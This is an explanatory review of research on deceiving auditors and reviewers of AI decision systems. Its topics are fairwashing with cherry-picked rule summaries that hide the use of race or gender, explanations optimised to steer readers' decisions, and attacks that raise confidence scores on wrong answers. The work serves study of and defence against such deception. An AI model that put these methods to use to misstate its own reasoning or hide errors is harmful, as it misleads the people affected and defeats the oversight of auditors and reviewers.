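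The company must also keep using the model that the auditor examined. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses companies that switch after the audit to a less fair model that gives the same answers on the audited cases. Larger audits and stricter fairness limits reduce the unfairness that such a company can hide, but do not eliminate it.

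## Simple rule summaries that conceal the use of race and gender

A provider can mislead an auditor who accepts a rule summary the provider wrote, without changing the model, the data or the explanation software. Many such summaries, a type of surrogate model, imitate the same model about equally well, and the provider can hand over the one that looks fairest. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and defined it as promoting the false belief that a model respects some ethical value. In their scenario, a company's customers complain of unfair decisions and demand one explanation that covers all their cases.

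### Searching for the fairest-looking rules

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the reader applies in order. The first rule that fits an applicant gives the answer, and a default answer covers everyone whom no rule fits. The team's program, LaundryML, first records the unfair model's decision about each complaining customer. It then searches for the list that minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

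Disagreement is the share of customers for whom the list and the model give different answers, so it equals one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the gap between the rates at which two groups, such as men and women, receive favourable answers. $K$ is the number of rules, and the small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the list short. The company chooses $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the program optimises only for the summary's accuracy and shortness, while higher values trade fidelity for a smaller gap.

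After finding the best list, the program bans one of the conditions that the list uses and searches again. Repeating this with other conditions produces many good lists, and the company picks the most convenient one. Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings and chose the one with the highest fidelity among those that at least halved the gap. The unfair models were random forests. The last column shows how an auditing tool called FairML ranked the sensitive feature's importance.

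| Data | Gap in the model | Gap in the list | Fidelity | Rank of sensitive feature, model → list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% | gender, 2nd → last |
| ProPublica's defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% | race, 5th → 13th |

The predictions of the rule list for defendants differ from the model's for about one person in four. An auditor who asked for the list's fidelity might well reject it, but the Adult Income list would be harder to reject.

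A single complaint is easier to answer because the list only has to match one decision and look fair among the people most similar to the complainant. At the highest $\beta$, the program could produce such a list for every woman in the Adult Income test, with no gap between the men and women most similar to her. It at least halved the gap for every Black defendant in the other test.

### New customers and updated models

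In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether an auditor could expose such a list by trying it on people it was not written for. They used four datasets and four kinds of model, set a ceiling on the gap, and looked for the most faithful summary below it. When the summary was a logistic regression with at most half the model's gap, fidelity exceeded 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card result is less impressive than it looks because those models had gaps of only 1 to 4 points, which left little to hide. Summaries made without a ceiling were only slightly more faithful.

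The fidelity and the gap stayed about the same for people whose data the search had not used, so the company could reuse the summary to justify later decisions. Many summaries also matched other models well. One that the team wrote for a neural network on the Adult Income data agreed with that network on 95% of cases and with three other kinds of model on 93 to 95%. Not every summary carried over this well. Those that did probably carried over because models trained on the same data mostly give the same answers. Checking for a drop in fidelity among new customers or after a model update is therefore an unreliable way to detect a misleading summary.

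Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk instead by computing the smallest and largest gap that any summary of a certain type could display at a given fidelity. If summaries with 95% fidelity can display anything from no gap to the model's full gap, a small gap in the company's summary is no evidence that the model's gap is small. The range was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

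### What fidelity leaves out

High fidelity offers little protection against a misleading summary. Suppose a bank's model approves 420 of 700 men (60%) and 120 of 300 women (40%). A summary copies these decisions but also approves 30 of the women the model refused. The summary's approval rate for women is then 50%, which halves the gap from 20 points to 10, yet its fidelity is still 97%. If it approves 60 of those women instead, the gap disappears and fidelity is 94%. Fidelity counts every case equally, so the smaller the disadvantaged group is, the fewer wrong answers it takes to hide the gap.

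An auditor who can calculate a rule summary's fidelity has the model's decisions and could count them by gender. A misleading summary can therefore deceive only auditors who accept the company's fidelity figure without checking it or who don't have data on gender.

Counting is less help when the summary hides which features the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a summary can do this with perfect fidelity. They consider a permitted feature $x_1$ and a forbidden feature $x_2$ that have the same value for every person. The model $B$ uses only the forbidden feature, and the summary $E$ uses only the permitted one:

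$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since $x_1=x_2$ for everyone, the summary and the model agree on every real case, but a reviewer who objects to the use of the forbidden feature would approve the summary and reject the model. The two can differ only on cases that never occur. For a made-up person with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the summary outputs 1 and the model outputs 0, so an auditor who may query the model freely needs only one such test to distinguish them.

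The second theorem covers the usual case, in which features do not match perfectly. It assumes that unrestricted rules describe the real model well, that another model can imitate the real one closely without the forbidden features, and that acceptable-looking rules describe this imitation almost as well as unrestricted rules would. Under these conditions, there is a set of acceptable-looking rules faithful enough to the real model to mislead the reviewer. Its error is at most the error of the unrestricted rules, plus twice the error of the imitation, plus the fidelity lost by restricting the rules. If the unrestricted rules have an error of 2%, the imitation has an error of 3%, and the restriction loses 1%, the misleading summary has a fidelity of at least 91%.

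The most important condition is the one about the imitation, which holds whenever postcode, income and similar features together reveal race. The theorem also relies on a very simple model of the reader, who trusts any sufficiently faithful summary that includes the desired features and leaves out the forbidden ones.

A perfectly faithful summary cannot hide unequal outcomes, because its rules produce the same decisions as the model. If the model in the example refuses more Black applicants, anyone who applies the rules to real applicants will see the same disparity. But the summary conceals the reason for the decisions, which matters where the model breaks a ban on using race at all.

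*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues more broadly that explanations computed after the fact can never certify that a decision process is fair, because past data do not show what caused a decision without further assumptions. This argument is strong when an auditor has only records, but weaker when the auditor can change a single input and run the model again, as in the example of the made-up person.

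### Comparing the summary's errors in each group

In the bank example, all the summary's mistakes concern women. The summary approves 30 (17%) of the 180 women the model refused, but none of the 280 refused men. An honest summary would probably make similar mistakes in both groups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned this into a test in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). For each group, the auditor calculates $T$, the share of the model's approvals that the summary also approves, and $F$, the share of the model's refusals that the summary approves. The auditor then combines the differences between the groups into one number using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. If that number exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the summary as fairwashed.

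The threshold cannot be zero. Even if $T$ and $F$ are identical for both groups,

$$\text{gap in the summary}=(T-F)\times\text{gap in the model}$$

With $T=95\%$ and $F=10\%$, a 20-point gap in the model becomes a 17-point gap in the summary, even though nobody has manipulated the summary. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that the risk of fairwashing cannot disappear completely as long as the model is unfair.

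On the COMPAS data, halving the gap in a decision tree that summarised a random forest quadrupled the divergence. Shamsabadi and colleagues also let the provider know about the test and search for a summary that would pass it. The model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could still submit a summary with no gap, and with a threshold of 0.1 it could reduce the gap to 10.7 points. A provider who can hide half the gap still has a good deal to gain, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe their test as robust. Stricter thresholds leave less room to hide the gap but presumably lead to more false accusations against honest providers.

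The test needs everyone's decision and sensitive feature, and these data are already enough to show the gap in the model's decisions between groups. The test adds evidence about whether the provider chose the summary to mislead, which a regulator would want before imposing a penalty. It would probably miss a summary that hides the use of race but is highly faithful to the model in both groups.

It would also miss a provider who gives the auditor a faithful summary of the wrong model. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) use "fairwashing" in this wider sense, where a company answers the auditor from a compliant model and its customers from a discriminatory one. In an audit of 750 queries on the Adult Income data, checking answers against an independent source 127 times gave a 70% chance of detecting the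 deception, even though the auditor had to guess gender from names.

### Law students judge a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether misleading summaries change people's minds. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom courts in several US states released on bail between 1990 and 2009. They counted a defendant as risky if he or she fled or committed a new crime. The reviewers were law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions.

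In a first round, 47 students marked which of the 37 features in the data a model should or should not use. They most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two desired features and was right about 83% of defendants. One of its rules labelled African-American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model consisted of readable rules, so the team could show it to some students and find out what they thought of it when they knew how it worked.

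To write the summaries, the team adapted MUSE, an existing program that describes a model in nested if-then rules. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a forbidden feature and raised a summary's score for each desired feature it included. One resulting rule classified a person accused of a felony as risky if they had previously missed a court date and had at least one prior arrest. For comparison, the team made one summary with both forbidden and desired features and another with neither.

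In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the summaries, chosen at random. They answered yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and gave their reasons.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
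| First summary | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second summary | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third summary | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

All the summaries described the same model and had nearly the same fidelity. Trust depended almost entirely on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and the students gave written reasons consistent with this. A warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent this pattern.

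Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give group sizes, but 41 people in four groups is about ten each. Even with groups this small, the difference between roughly 10% and roughly 80% is too large to be a plausible accident. The difference between 70% and 88% is only about two people, so it does not show that the desired features increased trust. The headline result is that the third summary made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but the exact ratio deserves little weight. The 9.1% was apparently one student in eleven, and a second yes in that group would have halved the ratio.

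A single yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how strongly a student trusts the model, and students answering an online survey bear no responsibility for the defendants. A judge or a court's procurement officer might ask for the model's record first. The first round may have influenced the result too, because the students had already told the researchers that race and gender were unacceptable and so had a reason to look for those words in the rules.

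### Questioning the model

As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani propose letting reviewers explore the model instead of reading one fixed summary. With a program called MUSE, a judge can ask how the model treats defendants of different races or genders. MUSE then writes separate rules for each group, which makes any difference in treatment visible. The six students who had not taken part in the main experiment tried this, and one (16.7%) trusted the model.

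A sample of six people is weak evidence, because a result of one in six is compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. For the 70% group, assuming ten students, the range starts at 35%, so the two ranges overlap. The result suggests that questioning may help, but a proper test would need many more reviewers, randomly assigned to a fixed summary or the interactive tool.

The remedy also depends on the reviewer thinking to ask about race. A reviewer worried about age or disability would have to ask about those separately. The tool must run on the real model, and if the provider operates it, a provider willing to forge the summary could forge the answers too.

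### Larger studies

There appears to be no direct replication of the bail study, but three larger experiments test parts of its conclusion.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay small loans. Participants first saw a biased model's prediction, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to it. The applicants' profiles listed gender for some participants and university for others. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the model could still disadvantage women when gender wasn't listed.

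The explanations helped people notice the bias when gender was shown, but not when the university was a proxy for it. These explanations were accurate, so a provider may be able to conceal discrimination by using a proxy and describing the model truthfully. In both versions, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women, even where they recognised that the model was unfair. Telling participants about the bias and which universities were women's colleges made them more likely to call the model unfair, and those who also saw explanations accepted more women. An auditor could supply this kind of information if someone has worked out which features reveal gender.

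In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) left race and gender visible and surrounded them with other facts. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group also saw the accuracy figures, and another saw those plus charts of the candidate's grades and the exam results of similar people.

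Everything on the screen was true, but the group shown the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and trusted it more than the group shown the least did. Of the 28 people who saw only the profiles and predictions, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule. Ratings of racial fairness rose with the added information, while ratings of gender bias did not change significantly. The effect is much smaller than in the bail study, perhaps because these participants could still see each candidate's race and gender.

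In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested how the layout of an explanation affects trust. Their experiments had 818 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Their biased model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. In one comparison, two groups saw explanations of this model, one in the plainest possible display and the other with extra graphs that appeared when the user pointed at a feature. The extra graphs lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, with almost no change in how well people understood the model. In another comparison, replacing the biased model with a fair one raised trust by 0.44. The extra graphs thus raised trust nearly half as much as the fair model did, though both effects are modest.

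Kaufman and colleagues mention only in passing that some participants also called the fair model discriminatory because its display listed sex and age. The law students did the reverse when they approved a racist model whose summary left out race. Both groups seem to have judged the models by the feature names they were shown.

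## Feature explanations computed to steer their reader

The misleading bail summary was based on a survey of law students to find out which features would reassure them. A program can also learn what sways people from records of their decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a small neural network to predict what people decide after they see AI advice and a feature attribution. They then used it to compute attributions that would push people towards a chosen decision, without changing the AI's recommendation. The attacker in this scenario needs control over the explanation on the screen but no access to the AI model.

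### Predicting the reader's decision

Li and Yin used four yes-or-no tasks. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. In the two text tasks, the attributions were scores for words.

The training data came from participants who each decided 15 cases with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Some saw LIME explanations and some saw SHAP. Others saw versions in which the program had randomly removed or exaggerated some contributions, which gave the network examples of how people respond to unusual explanations.

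| Task | Accuracy of the AI | People in the training data | Accuracy of the network that predicts their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 74% |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Biased text | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Toxic text | 86% | 42 | 76% |

The network receives the features of the case, the AI's recommendation, the attribution, and the product of each feature with its attribution. The product lets the network represent how a highlighted feature draws the reader's attention. The network's accuracy is modest, and assuming that people always follow the AI might be nearly as accurate on some tasks. The results when Li and Yin used the network to change people's decisions are better evidence that it had learned something about explanations.

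For a case $x$ with recommendation $y^m$ (1 or −1) and a target decision $\hat y$, the program looks for a new attribution $e'$ that solves

$$\min_{e'}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(H(x,y^m,e'),\,\hat y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr)=y^m$$

$H$ is the trained network, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which shrinks as the network gives the target decision a higher probability. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until the predicted probability of the target decision reaches about 90% or it has taken 100 steps. It does this five times and averages the results.

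The constraint requires the attributions to support the AI's recommendation on balance, but it doesn't require any single attribution to reflect what the model really used. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, with attributions of +0.5 for her degree, +0.2 for her occupation and −0.1 for her working hours. An attacker who wants the reader to disagree could change these to +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4. The total is still positive, so the explanation meets the constraint, but the strongest factor shown, her working hours, is now a reason to doubt the prediction.

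### Larger gaps between groups

Li and Yin took the attacker's role and tried to make people's decisions less fair. They set the target decision for each case by its group alone. For example, the program pushed readers to judge that every man earned more than $50,000 and every woman earned less. New participants then decided 15 cases each, with SHAP, LIME or manipulated explanations. All participants received the same AI recommendation for any given case.

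Fairness here means similar error rates in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that people answer with "yes", such as when participants predict that a defendant will reoffend but the defendant does not. The false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that people answer with "no". Li and Yin subtracted one group's rate from the other's, so a difference of zero is perfectly fair.

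| Task | Decision the attacker wanted | People shown SHAP / LIME / manipulated | Gap that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | high for men, low for women | 86 / 65 / 82 | false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | yes for Black defendants, no for white | 89 / 71 / 92 | false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | yes for Democratic-leaning texts, no for Republican-leaning | 60 / 59 / 71 | false negatives (p < 0.01) |
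| Toxic text | yes if the target is white, no if Black | 88 / 85 / 65 | false positives (p < 0.1) |

Four tasks and two kinds of error gave eight gaps to test. Three grew significantly at the 5% level, more than chance would normally produce. But no task showed the effect in both kinds of error, and a statistically significant effect can still be small. The analysis also adjusts for participants' trust in the AI, which the questionnaire measured after they had seen the explanations. If the explanations changed that trust, the adjustment could distort the comparison, although trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

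The reoffending result is the most worrying for a reviewer because an audit of the risk model would miss the added unfairness. It arose in the human decisions that were supposed to correct the model, while the model and its recommendations became no more biased.

### Whether readers noticed

Participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility, satisfaction and agreement with their own reasoning. The manipulated explanations scored about the same as LIME and SHAP on all five. However, each participant saw only one type, so nobody could compare a manipulated explanation with a genuine one. The ratings are also an indirect measure, because a participant may find one explanation odd and still give the whole set an average score. They do show that a provider who monitors user satisfaction would get no warning of the manipulation.

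Li and Yin recommend protecting records of how people interact with AI systems, since the attack depends on them. This is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who could pay people online to produce new records. Li and Yin recruited the 78 people for the income task this way, offering each $1.20 plus a possible $1 bonus, or at most about $170 in total. Stolen records would be more valuable if loan officers or judges react to explanations differently from online workers, which seems likely.

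Li and Yin also suggest teaching people how to interpret explanations, but even a reader who understands SHAP cannot tell from the screen whether the numbers came from it. Someone with access to the model can run SHAP and compare the results. This should expose attributions that began as random numbers, if the check uses the same settings and background data. Testing only whether the attributions add up to the right total would be much weaker, because an attacker can multiply them all by the same number to reach that total without changing their order.

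### The same program with a helpful target

Li and Yin then changed the program's target to the answer given by an existing method, which combines a person's unaided judgement with the AI's recommendation and was generally more accurate than either alone. The explanations therefore pushed readers to reject the AI's recommendation when it was probably wrong and accept it when it was probably right.

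Between 46 and 84 people per task saw these explanations. In three of the four tasks, their decisions were significantly more accurate than those of people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. The exception was toxic text, where people shown ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Again, participants' ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly.

The helpful and harmful versions use the same program under the same constraint, and both produce explanations that misstate the model's reasons. They differ only in the target, which the reader never sees. The reader therefore can't tell from the explanation whether someone is helping or manipulating them, and a provider could switch from one to the other without changing how the screen looks.

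Good results alone do not make it acceptable to steer people with explanations. A provider with a more accurate answer than the AI's can show it openly, or say that the AI is probably wrong. People might ignore such a message, which is the best argument for steering them. But steering also makes reviewers less effective as a check, because if the provider steers them towards a wrong answer, their agreement looks like independent confirmation of it.

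In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) review their own trials of a system that predicts how an explanation will influence a user and decides whether to show or emphasise it. The system is meant to guide people to better decisions without coercion. If every explanation it shows is genuine, the user gets a one-sided selection, which is less serious than false information but can still mislead.

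Gajos and co-authors also predict what a person is likely to choose, but use the prediction to explain how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own decision-making skills. Here the prediction is used to fill a gap in the reader's knowledge, and the reader can see what the explanation is meant to correct. Predicting people's reactions becomes manipulative when the provider uses the prediction to choose false or selective reasons and presents them as the actual basis for the AI's choice.

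### Matching the reader's own criteria

An explanation may also become more persuasive simply by resembling what the reader already thinks. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 people. Participants first made decisions without AI, and the team estimated from these how much weight each person gave to each feature. In the main part, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then decided again. The explanation was a mixture of two sets of weights:

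$$v(\alpha)=\alpha\,v_{\text{user}}+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{AI}}$$

The explanation shows the AI's criteria at $\alpha=0$ and the user's at $\alpha=1$. Suppose a user gives education a weight of 0.6 and working hours 0.1, while the AI reverses those weights. At $\alpha=0.75$, the explanation shows 0.475 for education and 0.225 for hours, so the AI appears to agree with the user about what matters most. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five settings of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The adjustment never changed the AI's predictions, and participants weren't told about it until the end.

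The effect depended on the task. People agreed with the AI significantly more often at settings of 0.75 and above when they predicted incomes or whether someone would want a second date. In the dating task, agreement also rose at 0.25 but apparently not reliably at 0.5, so the result at 0.25, the smallest adjustment, may be partly due to chance. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, their agreement with the AI did not change significantly, but their trust and satisfaction rose.

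That rise in trust could matter even though decisions stayed the same. A court official who feels that a risk tool reasons as they do might recommend buying it or stop checking it. Yang and colleagues also found that alignment made participants more uniformly susceptible, so the method may make cautious readers respond more like trusting ones, weakening a protection for some decisions.

Li and Yin did change people's decisions about reoffending. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured agreement with the AI, while Li and Yin measured errors in two groups. If manipulated explanations push some decisions away from the AI and others towards it, the gap in errors between the groups can grow while overall agreement stays the same.

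After learning about the adjustment, 71.8% of participants objected to it in high-stakes decisions, though participants were more tolerant of it in subjective ones. For high-stakes decisions, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory. People expected disclosure even for tasks where they accepted the adjustment. Neither this experiment nor Li and Yin's tested whether steering still works on people who know about it.

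### Persuading with true but irrelevant detail

A designer can steer readers without false attributions or a trained network. The bar-exam dashboard by Correll and colleagues made a discriminatory model look fairer using only accurate information. Its design follows an idea from *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, by Wall, Matzen and colleagues. The paper uses "trust junk" to mean graphics that raise trust without any meaningful connection to the model or data, and compares such design choices to knobs that a designer can turn up too far.

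The dashboard showed the three past candidates most similar to the current one, with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them. Most Black men in the data had passed, so these results hid that the model would have failed them all. The dashboard also showed charts of every feature in the data, which implied that the model used grades and class rank when it used only race and gender. The team deliberately left out measures of feature importance that would have revealed this.

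The fullest version made people more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Among participants who saw it, 89% of wrong answers matched the model's prediction, compared with 75% for the others. Those who saw the fullest version were also more satisfied with the explanation. Every group saw the name of the prestigious university that had supposedly developed the model, so the experiment can't show whether the name mattered.

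*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a contrasting result from an experiment in which participants acted as lenders. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Explanations that plainly state a model's discrimination can therefore help people resist it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to avoid the explanations while still asking for the predictions. Reviewers with a similar financial incentive might miss discrimination even if the provider does not hide it.

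### The Eurovision study

Adding a persuasive explanation does not always make people follow AI advice more. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, each of which had finished either first or last in its year. Participants heard 20 seconds of each song, read the lyrics and made a choice. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI and could change their answers. The team had set the predictions to be right only half the time.

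Half of the participants also saw a bogus explanation for each prediction. The team picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to write an explanation. Some of the explanations praised the singer's emotional delivery, although the AI making the predictions had supposedly received only the artist, country and lyrics.

Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't. The explanation group also thought the AI was less likely to predict the next winner. Yet they reported slightly more trust in it, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the others. No one in the explanation group remarked that the AI could not have known about the singer's delivery.

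This is weak evidence that bogus explanations reduce reliance. The difference is only three people, which is not statistically significant, and on average both groups followed the AI in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. The people in the explanation group also happened to do better before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), so they had more reason to keep their answers. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Still, the study is a useful warning against assuming that any plausible text will change a decision.

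*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also reports a null result. Participants welcomed explanations of the AI's advice, but did not accept the advice more often or feel more confident. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. An explanation may therefore draw attention away from the evidence that would reveal an error, even when it doesn't change how often people accept the advice.

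### Why the results differ

The Eurovision study's result doesn't contradict Li and Yin's. The Eurovision study compared bogus explanations with none, whereas Li and Yin compared manipulated explanations with genuine ones. Changing an explanation's content can alter decisions even if adding an explanation has no average effect.

The explanations were also chosen in different ways. A random line of lyrics is unrelated to what the reader finds convincing or to the decision an attacker wants. Li and Yin chose their attributions for their predicted effect on people, and Yang and colleagues fitted theirs to each individual. This difference probably matters most to an attacker, because it suggests that knowing the reader is more useful than plausible wording.

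Spillner and colleagues suspected that people had become attached to their answers by choosing first. But participants in Yang and colleagues' study also chose first, and explanations still changed how often they agreed with the AI. The subjectivity of a song contest doesn't explain the resistance either, since predicting a second date is at least as subjective.

The quality of the advice is a more likely reason. The Eurovision AI was no more accurate than a coin toss and contradicted about half of each person's correct answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, used an AI that predicted with 73% accuracy whether students would drop out. Participants again chose first, but they switched to the AI's answer in 43% of disagreements.

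The 2025 study also found that the explanation's format and the reader's experience with AI matter. It compared 283 people who saw no explanation, highlighted data, a bar chart or a written text. The text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 among people without AI experience (uncertainty range 2 to 22) and by about 1.8 among people with it. Inexperienced readers of the text switched in 77% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. However, the format comparison is flawed because the text and bar chart groups received advice from a real model, while the other two groups received suggestions the team had set in advance.

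Many participants barely read the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation in 45% of cases, and 87% of them missed an instruction hidden in one of the explanations. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. They took nearly twice as long when it disagreed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites earlier evidence that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one by its content. If so, an attacker who only wants people to accept the AI's advice may need little more than a professional-looking display, but one who wants to change particular decisions needs an explanation that people read.

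None of these experiments compared random, genuine and optimised explanations of the same advice. Such a test would show how much an attacker gains from a model of the reader, and whether the gain is similar for written rationales like those in *When AI Persuades* (2026).

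## Confidence scores raised on errors or lowered for chosen people

A reviewer who never reads the explanation may still look at the confidence score, and organisations often base rules on it. A hospital might let software report every X-ray on which its model is at least 95% confident and send the rest to a radiologist. A lender might automate decisions when confidence is above 80% and pass the rest to an employee. Withholding the model's answer below such a threshold is called abstention. Anyone who can move the score across the threshold can control which cases a person examines without changing any of the model's answers.

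An outsider who can edit the model's input might raise the confidence score on a wrong answer so that nobody checks it. A provider might lower the score for people it would rather not serve.

### Making wrong answers look safer than right ones

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked image classifiers through the image. A classifier's answer changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two classes, and its confidence is usually low near that boundary. Their program moves correctly classified images towards the boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images further away:

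$$\tilde x=\begin{cases}x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\kappa(x)\bigr)&\text{if the model's answer is right}\\[2pt] x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\kappa(x)\bigr)&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the confidence in the predicted class and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which each pixel value moves. If the step changes the predicted class, the program halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step works, it leaves the image unchanged. In one example, a network correctly labelled a picture of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a pair of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, neither label had changed, but the network was more confident about the binoculars.

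To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv sorted all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set by confidence. For every possible cut-off, they calculated the error rate among the images at or above it, then averaged these rates. A low average means the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A score unrelated to correctness would give an average equal to the model's overall error rate $e$. The last column here shows the worst possible average, $e\,(1+\ln(1/e))$, which would occur if every wrong answer ranked above every right one.

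| Network | Accuracy before and after | No attack | Attacker has the network | Attacker has only substitutes | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.457 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.553 | 0.301 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.625 | 0.318 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.522 | 0.360 | 0.566 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.572 | 0.298 | 0.617 |

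On EfficientNetB0, the attack came within 1% of the worst possible confidence ranking, in which every wrong answer ranks above every correct one. A user who accepted only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence would have received almost nothing but errors, even though the model still classified about 78% of images correctly.

The attacker with access to the network changed each pixel value by at most 1.3 levels out of 255. An attacker without access computed the changes on ten ResNet50 networks of their own and used only the target's predicted label. This second attack allowed changes of up to 13 levels and did the most harm when the target was also a ResNet50.

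Changes of only about an eighth of a level raised EfficientNetB0's figure from 0.069 to 0.292. But ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the picture would erase a change that small. An attacker would have to alter the numbers after the software had loaded the image, which requires deeper access than swapping a file.

The program must also know which answers are wrong, and an attacker who already knew this for every image would have little need for the model. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a more accurate model to guess which answers are wrong, or changing confidence scores regardless of whether the answers are correct. Their example is a lender that grants loans only when its model is very confident of repayment. An attacker trying to bankrupt the lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "refuse". Galil and El-Yaniv tested only images,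 though, and a loan applicant can't make tiny changes to thousands of values on a form.

Other ways of calculating confidence gave limited protection. Averaging the outputs of ten ResNet50 networks roughly halved the damage from changes of an eighth of a level (0.134 instead of 0.269), but made little difference against changes of up to 1.3 levels. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain. On small pictures, the error rate among the answers it gave rose from 0.7% to 8.3%.

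### Four calibration attacks

An attacker might have aims other than reversing the order of the scores. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tests four attacks that all keep the predicted label. The attack that lowers confidence searches for an image that minimises the gap between the predicted class's score and that of its closest rival, $\hat p_k-\max_{j\neq k}\hat p_j$. The attack that raises confidence minimises $1-\hat p_k$. The other two combine these. One of the models tested was a ResNet-50 that was right on 88% of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

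| Attack | Effect on the scores | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence | lowers all of them | 47% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | raises all of them | 99.6% | 0.12 |
| Maximum miscalibration | lowers them on right answers, raises them on wrong ones | 50% | 0.61 |
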